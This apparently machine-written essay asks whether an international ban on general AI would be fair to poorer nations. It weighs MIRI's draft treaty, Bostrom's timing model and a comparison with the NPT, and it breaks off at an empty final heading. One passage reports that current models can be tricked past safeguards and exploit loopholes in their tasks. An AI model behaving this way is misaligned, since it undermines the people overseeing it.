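# Would a ban on general AI be fair to poorer nations?

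## What a ban on general AI would be, and what makes one unfair

A ban on general AI would be a law, in most proposals an international treaty, forbidding anyone to build artificial intelligence that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. No such treaty is in force. The researchers and campaigners who want one doubt that anyone can make such systems safe before companies build them. Some critics say a ban would hurt poorer nations most, because they stand to gain most from faster growth and better medicine, or that it would keep today's leading countries ahead. Others think poorer nations would bear the dangers of general AI and get little of the profit, so a ban would help them. "Poorer nations" here means the countries the World Bank classifies as low-income or lower-middle-income, such as Malawi and India.

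### General AI and superintelligence

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs at human level or better across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has a settled meaning. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner collects rival definitions of AGI, including two from OpenAI: systems "generally smarter than humans", and autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. She notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She explains that AI abilities are jagged, meaning that a system can be superb at one task and poor at the next, so it may satisfy one definition years before another.

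Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives a further reason in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*: people's abilities at any given task vary so much that there is no single human level to match. For him, "full" AGI must perform as well as top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no existing system does.

A treaty needs a more precise definition than this, because inspectors must have something to measure. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which limits the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer may use to train one model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, address the problem in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The draft defines superintelligence as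 AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", an ability that would be dangerous to test for. It therefore treats anyone who breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence.

Their draft, like most current proposals, bans superintelligence by name, but it would also rule out general AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AGI able to automate AI research could quickly produce superintelligence, so they want development halted before such AGI is built. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop development even earlier. They write in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that because no one knows where the dangerous threshold lies, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research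 and development entirely". The fairness question therefore covers everything between today's models and superintelligence, including systems that might have been useful and harmless.

### Bans, pauses and pacing

A ban legally prohibits building general AI or superintelligence, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a halt for a stated period. Pacing means deliberately slowing work on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, without stopping it.

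Politicians and campaigners often mix these up or ask for several at once. US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams's *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants Congress both to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, by online video creators, calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements", which is pacing. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, also calls for pacing. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed it, asking the US government to work with other states to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

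If a country is waiting for general AI to produce a new vaccine, a five-year pause would make it wait about five years longer, while an open-ended ban may mean that nobody now alive there gets that vaccine. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposed restrictions are meant to end eventually because broad restrictions give up benefits, yet few people have worked out how they would end.

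### The main proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference is hard to see, because nobody may build superintelligence until both conditions are met, and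 the statement gives no date for that.

The second condition also doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree. Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64 percent wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most other countries.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a global ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and they want governments to prevent it for decades. Under their proposal, states would halt production of advanced AI chips, monitor existing ones and outlaw research that makes AI algorithms more efficient. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on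 the book's website, they propose barring individuals from owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s, Nvidia chips that cost around $30,000 each. They argue that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, whereas setting it too high would kill everyone. This reasoning about chip ownership also applies to the ban as a whole, and much of the dispute about poorer nations is over whether excess caution would do so little harm.

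Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training, forbids research towards superintelligence and inspects chips to verify compliance. Existing AI applications would stay available. The halt might last decades. The first drawback they list is that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

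Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, renewed the demand in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

These proposals share the premise that safe general AI may not be achievable before somebody builds an unsafe version. Scher and colleagues argue for this premise from how developers make current AI. An automated training process, not an engineer, sets the billions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell from those weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Despite developers' best efforts on easier problems, users can still trick models into producing forbidden outputs, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks.

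People differ widely in how strongly they hold the premise. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively soon. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI outperforms humans at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries impose strict measures against far smaller risks.

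### Who builds frontier AI, and who writes the rules

A ban would directly stop work in very few countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the United States and China as far ahead of all other countries in AI development. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models and current to August 2026, shows that the two countries have nearly all estimated frontier training compute.

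AI hardware is similarly concentrated. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China has about 11 percent of AI computing measured by electrical power, a figure that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes from Epoch's data. The same forecast assumes that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold around 11 percent in 2031. These figures measure different things (clusters, buildings and power) and can't be combined into one ranking, but they all show that computing is concentrated in a few countries.

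Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. About 65 percent of people in the least developed countries are offline, and only 12 percent of those countries have a national AI strategy, according to *Ensuring AI benefits everyone is key to development in the global South* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. So a ban would close few laboratories in poorer nations. These nations would mainly lose the chance to later use general AI built by American and Chinese firms.

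Rule-making is lopsided too. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mainly in the global South, were party to none. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that this need not be alarming, because the seven are the members of the G7 and it makes sense for the countries where AI has advanced most to go first. But China is one of those countries and is not in the G7, so the argument explains less than it seems to.

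The 2024 count also predates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes as a UN summit in Geneva for governments, companies, academics and civil society. Taking part in a dialogue does not give a country a vote on a treaty. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that someone at another UN meeting in Geneva that July asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, what would give the global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She began by conceding that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". Chatham House notes in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) that the world has over 40 types of AI governance instrument and that most governance is voluntary.

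### Burden, lock-in and procedure

People who call a ban unfair to poorer nations may be making any of three complaints, and each could be right even if the other two are wrong.

The burden complaint is that a ban harms poor countries more than rich ones. If general AI would have brought expert diagnosis to districts without doctors, people in rural Malawi would lose more from a ban than people in Boston.

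The lock-in complaint is that a ban would make the present ranking of countries hard to change later. A ban could do this without hurting poor countries this year, if the leading countries kept their chips, models and trained engineers while everyone else lost the chance to catch up. But lock-in can also happen without a ban. ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*, an opinion article published after the BRICS summit of September 2026, warns that the global South may end up permanently as "data providers and end-users" as AI is developing now. Anyone who makes this complaint against a ban has to show that the ban would make the ranking harder to change than the current AI race does.

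The procedural complaint is that poor countries did not agree to the ban. In *Ahimsa against extinction*, published in an Indian newspaper, Kumar (2026) argues that decisions to accelerate, slow or constrain frontier AI affect everyone, and that the rest of the world cannot be "merely a decision-taker". The draft by Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of the governing council, which is the sort of arrangement he fears. Yet the complaint applies equally to building general AI, which nobody has asked Malawians about either. A UN press release that IISD quotes in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warns that the impacts of "unleashing AI" may fall on most people "without their having any say".

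The distinction between these complaints matters because they call for different remedies. Money could address the complaint about burden without changing the ranking of countries. Giving every state a vote would address the complaint about procedure, but the ban would still cost as much.

Philosophers distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns who ends up with the benefits and burdens, from procedural fairness, which concerns who takes part in the decision and on what terms. A ban that left rich countries with excellent AI and poor ones with none would be distributively unfair even if every government had signed it. If two governments settled the ban between themselves, it would be procedurally unfair, even if the result suited everyone.

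A forgone benefit is a gain that the ban prevents or delays, such as a malaria drug that general AI would have found in 2032 but human chemists find in 2045. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. For example, an extra year of healthy life counts for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise die at forty than to someone who would otherwise die at ninety. One way to calculate this is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing levels. Raising a person from 1 to 4 then adds 1 to the total, while the same three-point gain from 9 to 12 adds less than half as much. Prioritarians will give extra weight to forgone benefits in poorer nations, but they must give the same extra weight to any harm that general AI does there.

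### Where the positions part

People disagree partly about facts: whether general AI could bring poorer nations growth and health that permitted AI could not, whether the gains would reach them or stay with the firms that own the data centers, and how likely catastrophe is without a ban. Someone who believes MIRI's estimate of 90 percent will accept the loss of almost any benefit to prevent catastrophe, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand will object to making sick people wait.

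Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, a ban lasting decades looks harmful, because many who bear the delay would die before it ended. People who also count future generations will accept a longer wait. Governments may appeal to the right to development, the claim in a 1986 UN declaration that peoples are entitled to economic, social and cultural development. They then have to decide whether a shared danger can limit that right.

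An unfair ban might be made fairer by following climate law's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but richer states and those more responsible for the problem carry more of it. Benefit-sharing, meaning arrangements that give countries without advanced AI access to it, money from it or the means to use it, might also offset the burden. That would require that there still be benefits to share when nobody may build general AI, and that the countries promising them can be made to deliver.

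## The argument that a ban costs the worst-off most

People who are poor, ill or old may not live to see safer AI, so waiting for it is easier for those with decades of comfortable life ahead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives the most developed version of the argument that delay would hurt the worst-off most. Bostrom is better known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought his abstract to a wider public in a post also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

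Bostrom still takes extinction seriously, but he points out that life without superintelligence is deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He prefers to compare building it to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often make. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the patient has only months left, and if it succeeds, gains years of better health. Whether to operate depends on how risky the operation is, how long the patient would last without it, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

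The patient in this comparison stands for everyone now alive. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, so he counts extinction as bad only because it would cut short about eight billion lives.

### The break-even risk

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

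Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom has since said that he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. He also tries a smaller gain, in which success gives people 60 more years instead of 40, and the break-even risk falls to 33 percent. That is still an extraordinary gamble for twenty extra years. The drop from 97 percent shows how much the higher figure depends on the assumption that ageing would end.

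The general rule is to launch if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying without AGI, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Someone who faces a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so in the simple model m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The fraction compares the life a person stakes with the life they might win. If life after success is twice as good as life now, the break-even risk in the 60-year case rises from 33 to 67 percent.

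Poverty affects m₀ and q₀. For people who are more likely to die soon, or whose lives are harder, the fraction is smaller, so the break-even risk is higher.

### How long to wait

A third option is to launch later. Researchers could use the time to make AI safer, but people would go on dying while they worked. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, so the wait is worth it. Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year raises the chance of success only from 90 to 91 percent while 2.5 percent of people still die, so waiting is no longer worth it.

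In Bostrom's model, waiting stops paying when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With the numbers above this comes to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to get there.

He then adds three complications. The first is discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. This weakens the case for hurrying, because most of the 1,400 years are very far off. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 to 44 percent. The second is a better quality of life after success, which strengthens the case for hurrying. The third is risk aversion, which favours waiting, because few people would accept a coin flip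 between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

The table gives the best delay in each version of Bostrom's model when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
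| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are much shorter than a ban lasting several decades, but they depend on safety research going fairly well. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year and the risk starts at 80 percent, the best delay in the last version is about 32 years. If research achieves nothing, launching is never worthwhile at that level of risk. So someone who puts the risk above 90 percent, as MIRI's leadership does, and expects slow progress on safety could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions and still want a ban lasting decades.

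Bostrom also argues that the timing of a delay matters. Once a working AGI exists, researchers can test that system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and he expects a burst of progress on safety in the first weeks or months. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on general AI would stop development before researchers had a working system to test, so his argument counts against a ban far more than against a late pause. He also fears that a pause might never end.

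### Why the poor, the sick and the old would go first

The best launch date depends on how long a person can expect to live. As calculated above, someone with 40 expected years should wait until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. By the same formula, a sick person with ten expected years should wait only until it has fallen to about 48 percent, because each year of waiting carries a one-in-ten chance that she will die before the launch.

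Bostrom gives two reasons why the worst-off should want general AI sooner. Their lives now are harder or shorter, so they have less to lose and more to gain. The sick and the old are also less able to wait for better odds.

Bostrom says that people now alive in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. If the typical Malawian is a teenager and the typical Italian is middle-aged, the Malawian could have more years left and so more reason to be patient, which would reverse the argument. But life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and by Bostrom's comparison the youth of poor countries only narrows the gap in remaining years.

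He cites two demographic papers for this claim but gives no figures. If the gap is only a year or two, the argument from poverty depends almost entirely on quality of life, because people in poor and rich countries would be about equally able to wait. A national average is also a poor guide to the interests of a healthy 20-year-old in Lilongwe, who has much more to lose from an early catastrophe than her grandmother does.

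Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so it favors an earlier launch of general AI if the worst-off would gain from one. Bostrom distinguishes this view from the more familiar idea that poor people benefit more from the same resource. A hundred dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, but it could help a rich man just as much if he has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

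### Which lives count as short

A prioritarian has to decide who is worst off, which depends partly on length of life. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it.

One way to identify the worst-off is to count the years a person has left. By that measure old people are badly off, and giving them priority brings the launch date forward because they benefit from an early launch. Another way is to count the years a person has already lived, which makes the young the worst off and pushes the date back. Bostrom thinks this second measure is a mistake. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a better claim to the drug just because he has lived fewer years.

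Counting the total length of a life treats those two equally, which Bostrom finds more plausible. In rich countries this measure also favours an earlier launch, because young people there can expect decades of medical progress and so longer lives than people who are now old. He says the implication for poor countries isn't obvious without detailed figures. Many children there die in infancy, so newborns have short expected lives, while adults who have survived childhood can expect much longer ones.

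The "full cup" view is the most difficult one for Bostrom's argument. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 adds little, so most of the 1,400 years count for little. The young then have the strongest claim, because they are not yet sure of reaching 70 and an early catastrophe could kill them before they do. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later on this view.

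Even so, the full cup view can give poor people more reason than rich people to want an early launch. In a made-up example, one 20-year-old lives in a poor country and expects to die at 60, while another lives in a rich country and expects to reach 80. If superintelligence would let the first reach 70, she has 40 years left without it and 50 with it, so her break-even risk is 20 percent. The second has no years to gain that this view counts, so he should accept no risk unless life also becomes much better. Both should be far more cautious than in Bostrom's main model.

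Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the things that now go with it, such as pain, illness and loneliness. If medicine restored people's youth, he sees no reason why their lives should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently wanted to go on living even in poor health, which is good evidence against the claim that very old people get little from extra time. But a person can value her own extra years and still think that a child's first seventy should take priority.

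### If the benefits do not reach everyone

All of these calculations assume that a successful launch lengthens everybody's life, which for poorer nations is the most important assumption Bostrom makes. He notes that citizens of the country leading AGI development might benefit more than others, but treats the question of who benefits as outside his paper's scope.

In an example with invented numbers, a rich person has 40 years left to live and would have 60 after a successful launch. A poor person has 35 years left and would also have 60 if the new medicine reached her. Anyone it didn't reach would gain no years.

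If she is certain of access, her break-even risk is 1 − 35/60, or 42 percent, compared with 33 percent for the rich person. So far Bostrom is right that she should be more willing than he is to take the gamble.

Now suppose she has only a 30 percent chance of access. After a successful launch she can expect 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 35 = 42.5 years, and her break-even risk falls to 18 percent. It equals the rich person's when her chance of access is 70 percent. Below that, she should accept less risk than the rich person.

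Late access has much the same effect. Suppose the medicine is certain to reach her country, but only after a delay, while the rich person gets it at once. With a constant yearly risk of death, as in Bostrom's models, a person with a life expectancy of 35 more years has about a 70 percent chance of surviving the next 12.5 years. If the medicine takes longer than that to arrive, she again has more reason than he does to be cautious. The sections on health and growth cover the evidence on whether medicine and income from advanced AI would reach poor people that quickly.

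Imperfect access can also reverse the prioritarian argument. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent and the poor person's chance of access is 30 percent. The launch then gives the rich person five more expected years and takes about three from the poor person. A prioritarian who counts the poor person's years double will oppose the launch, even though the same extra weight led Bostrom to favor launching sooner.

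The example leaves out quality of life, and including it strengthens Bostrom's argument. If success doubled the quality of the poor person's life when it reached her, and left the rich person's unchanged, her break-even risk would return to 42 percent even with a 30 percent chance of access. Even without that improvement in quality, the same chance of access gives her a break-even risk of 92 percent if 1,400 years are at stake instead of 60. Unequal access therefore weakens his argument most when the benefits are ordinary ones, such as better drugs and more doctors, and much less when the benefit is an end to ageing.

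A reader made the same objection in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. The reader listed ways the benefits might stay with a few people, including capture by elites, the exclusion of whole countries and slow diffusion. The reader then imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live to 1,400. Humanity's average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and by that measure launching superintelligence would be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe were below about one in 80,000.

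Another commenter thought Bostrom had left out a worse possibility, that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Even a launch that went well for its owners would then harm the powerless. Suppose that, in the example above, people the medicine doesn't reach have 25 years left instead of 35 because they lose their work or their political power. With a 30 percent chance of access, the poor person's break-even risk then falls from 18 percent to just over 1 percent.

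While defending his focus on living people, Bostrom himself remarked in the same thread that voters and governments "care relatively little" about people in other countries. If so, the governments and companies that first controlled superintelligence might not hurry to share it with Malawi.

### Objections about future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today". He finds it odd because Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to the quadrillions of people who might live in the far future. If their lives count, extinction is incomparably worse than a delay, and break-even risks such as 33 or 97 percent no longer make sense. A commenter on LessWrong added that earlier generations, reasoning as Bostrom does, would have risked humanity's survival for any faint hope of immortality.

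Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one part of a more plausible ethics and wants to know what follows from that part alone. He said that he had already written several papers about future generations, and that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

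Another commenter tested how much depends on this by re-running Bostrom's basic model with one change. People were now willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety research removing a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. When people were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case.

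So a modest concern for future people is enough to justify a pause of a decade or so, but a ban of several decades would require a much greater sacrifice from people now alive. During an 11-year wait, about a quarter of people with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years would die, compared with two-thirds of those with ten. A campaigner who appeals to future generations is therefore asking the most of people who are already close to death, many of them poor. This part of Bostrom's argument still holds despite the objection, assuming the benefits would have reached them.

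### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that the calculation counts only how long and how well people live, when they care about much else. He suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction for a chance of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, commenting on LessWrong, mentioned that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

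Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He writes that an old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but that they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. That may be true of affection between living relatives, but no opposite wish cancels the wish that the world should not end. Bostrom agreed that this preference needs separate treatment in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has postponed and may never write.

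Consent is the objection that bears most directly on poorer nations. Häggström says that Bostrom's paper never mentions it, which he calls shockingly elitist. A heart patient agrees to an operation that risks only his own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people in Malawi who have never heard of it. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, since that would amount to a complete prohibition.

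In reply to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said he was weighing the consequences of different choices, and that one can do this no matter who should decide. A surgeon's estimate of the odds is useful to a patient who will decide for himself. Bostrom added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is worth knowing which way to nudge them.

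This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what anyone may do with the result. Even if an early launch would make a poor person better off, it doesn't follow that an American company may take the risk on her behalf. A government that bans general AI to protect her is also deciding for her, yet Häggström asks for majority consent to building superintelligence but not to a ban.

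Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author lets a bold claim circulate and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying maximises life expectancy under certain assumptions. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

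## The argument that a ban protects the countries already ahead

The lock-in complaint is that a ban would help the countries already ahead stay there, which is a separate issue from Bostrom's argument about how long people live. If every government signed a ban and kept to it, the same rule would bind the United States and Malawi, but only the United States would have a head start to preserve.

The people who draft a ban may sincerely fear human extinction and still keep their own countries ahead for decades. A ban might also take away a poor country's best chance to catch up. Rich countries owe much of their lead to doctors, engineers and universities that took generations to build, and machines that did expert work cheaply would reduce that advantage. According to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, developing countries hope AI will let them skip whole stages of development,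 as mobile phones let them skip landlines. If they are right, a ban would leave them to develop by the slower route that rich countries took.

US Vice President J.D. Vance made a similar argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he warned that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a study for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, quotes the remark. Vance was arguing against regulation of an industry that American companies dominate, so his interests are not those of poorer nations. Uribe Terán worries that developing countries will end up on the margins because they lack infrastructure, money and technical skills, and no ban has caused those shortages.

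### Kicking away the ladder

People who make this argument usually borrow an image from development economics, that of a country kicking away the ladder it climbed. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries had grown rich through policies they later told poor countries to avoid. Britain and the United States protected their young industries with tariffs and subsidies. American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged around 40 percent for much of the nineteenth century. Once their firms could beat foreign rivals, both countries argued for free trade, and by the 1990s rich countries were pressing it on poor ones through loan conditions and trade agreements. Chang took his title from Friedrich List, a German economist who made the same accusation against Britain in 1841.

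The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded. If other countries had high tariffs and stayed poor, tariffs may not explain why Britain and America grew rich.

It is even less certain that general AI is a ladder to wealth. The United States was rich long before it had AI companies, and no country has yet grown rich on general AI. The leading countries have not built it either, so a ban would make them give up the chance too. Chang's charge would fit much better if a treaty let countries keep what they had built before a certain date and forbade everyone else to build the same.

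### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply.

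In return, Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge, taking into account the needs of developing areas. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its governments objected that the treaty divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that the have-nots had to accept firm obligations and inspections while the haves only had to negotiate disarmament. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

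Technical cooperation has done some good. The IAEA has helped poorer members with cancer radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. With its support, Zanzibar eliminated the tsetse fly from its main island in the 1990s by releasing sterilised males. But the agency's main fund for this work depends on voluntary contributions and totals roughly €90 million a year for well over a hundred countries. Nuclear power has spread much less. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, though that is due more to the cost of reactors than to the treaty.

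India did surprisingly well outside the treaty. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the countries that export nuclear technology cut off most nuclear trade with it for over thirty years. In 2008 they made an exception for India, so it got much of what Article IV offers and kept its bombs.

The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mostly because Washington and Moscow reduced their arsenals as the Cold War ended. But all five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have nuclear weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave up their best means of pressure when its initial 25-year term ended in 1995. They agreed to extend it indefinitely instead of for another fixed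 period, so the nuclear states no longer had to earn its renewal.

India was therefore largely right that the bargain was unequal, but that doesn't show other countries were wrong to sign. As Scher and colleagues note, experts generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, and a poor country is safer without a nuclear-armed neighbour. A treaty can keep the leading countries ahead and still leave those at the bottom better off than they would be without it.

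### What the draft agreement would fix in place

Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's preamble on the NPT's, and they too want to preserve access to the technology's peaceful benefits. But their central prohibition exempts no country. They point out that the NPT contains a weapon that already exists, while their agreement would prevent superintelligence from being built at all. They cite the protocol prohibiting blinding laser weapons as their precedent for this. The United States could not build superintelligence either, and they list the loss of its technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

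Other parts of the draft are less equal. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so countries that stay out would lose access to both. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join, partly for security and for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would consider economic sanctions against those that don't. A government that followed India's example would probably lose more than India did, since AI chips have many more everyday uses than nuclear fuel.

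Scher and colleagues would start the governing council with only the United States and China. They argue that no agreement can work without those two and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Malawi doesn't have the kind of leverage that the Netherlands gets from making the machines that print advanced chips.

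They also explain why a ban has to bind countries that are behind. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft has to stop followers because they might catch up. This gives some force to the argument that a ban protects the countries already ahead, even though those countries must stop too.

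The draft contains something like the NPT's 1967 cut-off. It would limit new training runs to less computation than developers used for some models in 2025, but people could keep using those models. Countries that are behind could therefore not legally train a model with as much computation as some that the leading countries already have.

The two oversized models that Scher and colleagues mention, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are open-weight, so poorer nations could download them, but they could not download the best American models. Countries that are behind could also do more within the limit as training methods improved. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fivefold gap would take about a year and a half to close. But the draft also restricts the research behind these improvements, so most of them would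 have to come before the draft took effect.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

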